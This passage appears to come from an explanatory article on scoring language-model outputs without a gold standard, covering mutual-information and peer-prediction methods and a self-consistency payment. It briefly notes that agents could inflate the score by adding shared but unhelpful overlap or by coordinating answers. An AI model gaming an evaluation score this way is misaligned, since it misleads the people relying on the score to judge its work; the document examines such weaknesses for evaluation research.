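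*Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (2024) compares how informative different models' reviews of papers are by estimating the mutual information between texts, without forecasting whole answers. The estimate requires the probabilities a language model gives to a text, which many commercial services do not provide.

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, show a language model two texts, such as two summaries, and ask only for a yes or no on whether both come from the same source. The score is the share of matching pairs that get a yes minus the share of mismatched pairs that get a yes. If the model answers yes for 90% of the matching pairs and 15% of the mismatched pairs, the score is 0.75. This has the same form as Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment, with a language model determining what counts as agreement.

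The researchers tested the score on ten sets of translations, summaries and paper reviews. For each set, they instructed about 30 agents to work faithfully, change the style, make little effort or distort the content. The score separated good-faith agents from the rest in all ten sets. When the same model instead judged which of two texts was better, its judgments reached the researchers' threshold for a medium-sized difference in four sets when it had no reference text and in nine when it had one.

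A harder test was to tell pairs of faithful texts from pairs with only one faithful text. Chance is 50%, and the score ranked a faithful pair above a mixed pair 70% to 77% of the time in nine sets, but only 54% of the time for paper reviews. Robertson and Koyejo then altered one set of summaries, for example by changing the case of every fifth letter or adding the same string of characters to each text. The score's success rate stayed above 70%, while the judge's fell to between 54% and 67% with a reference text and about 50% without one.

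These alterations also raised the score slightly, because they gave the texts more in common. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that agents could add "shared but unhelpful overlap", and they did not test agents that deliberately try to match each other. Students who grade only the spelling create this kind of overlap. The score is better suited to summaries than to questions on which most agents share a false belief, because in a summary all the agents have the document and the aim is to preserve its content.

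### Comparing a model with itself

A language model can answer the same question many times, and Robertson (2026), in *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers*, uses this to do without peers. One version of the payment works as follows:

1. The model answers a question twice, in separate runs.
2. If the two answers differ, it scores −1.
3. If they match, the designer gives it randomly chosen questions until one of its answers matches the first answer again. The score is the number of questions this takes, minus one.

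A high score means the model answers this question consistently and rarely gives the same answer to other questions. On average, the score measures how much the model's answers reveal about which question it received, and distorting the answers cannot increase it. The number of extra runs is random and has no upper limit, so the compute needed is hard to predict.

Without peers to match, an expert model no longer has a reason to repeat the crowd's mistake. If it always answers Maine to the Africa question, and answers Maine to one in 50 questions overall, it scores 49 on average for that answer. But a model that always answers Florida to the Africa question, and gives that answer equally rarely overall, also scores 49, so the score cannot distinguish knowledge from a consistent mistake.
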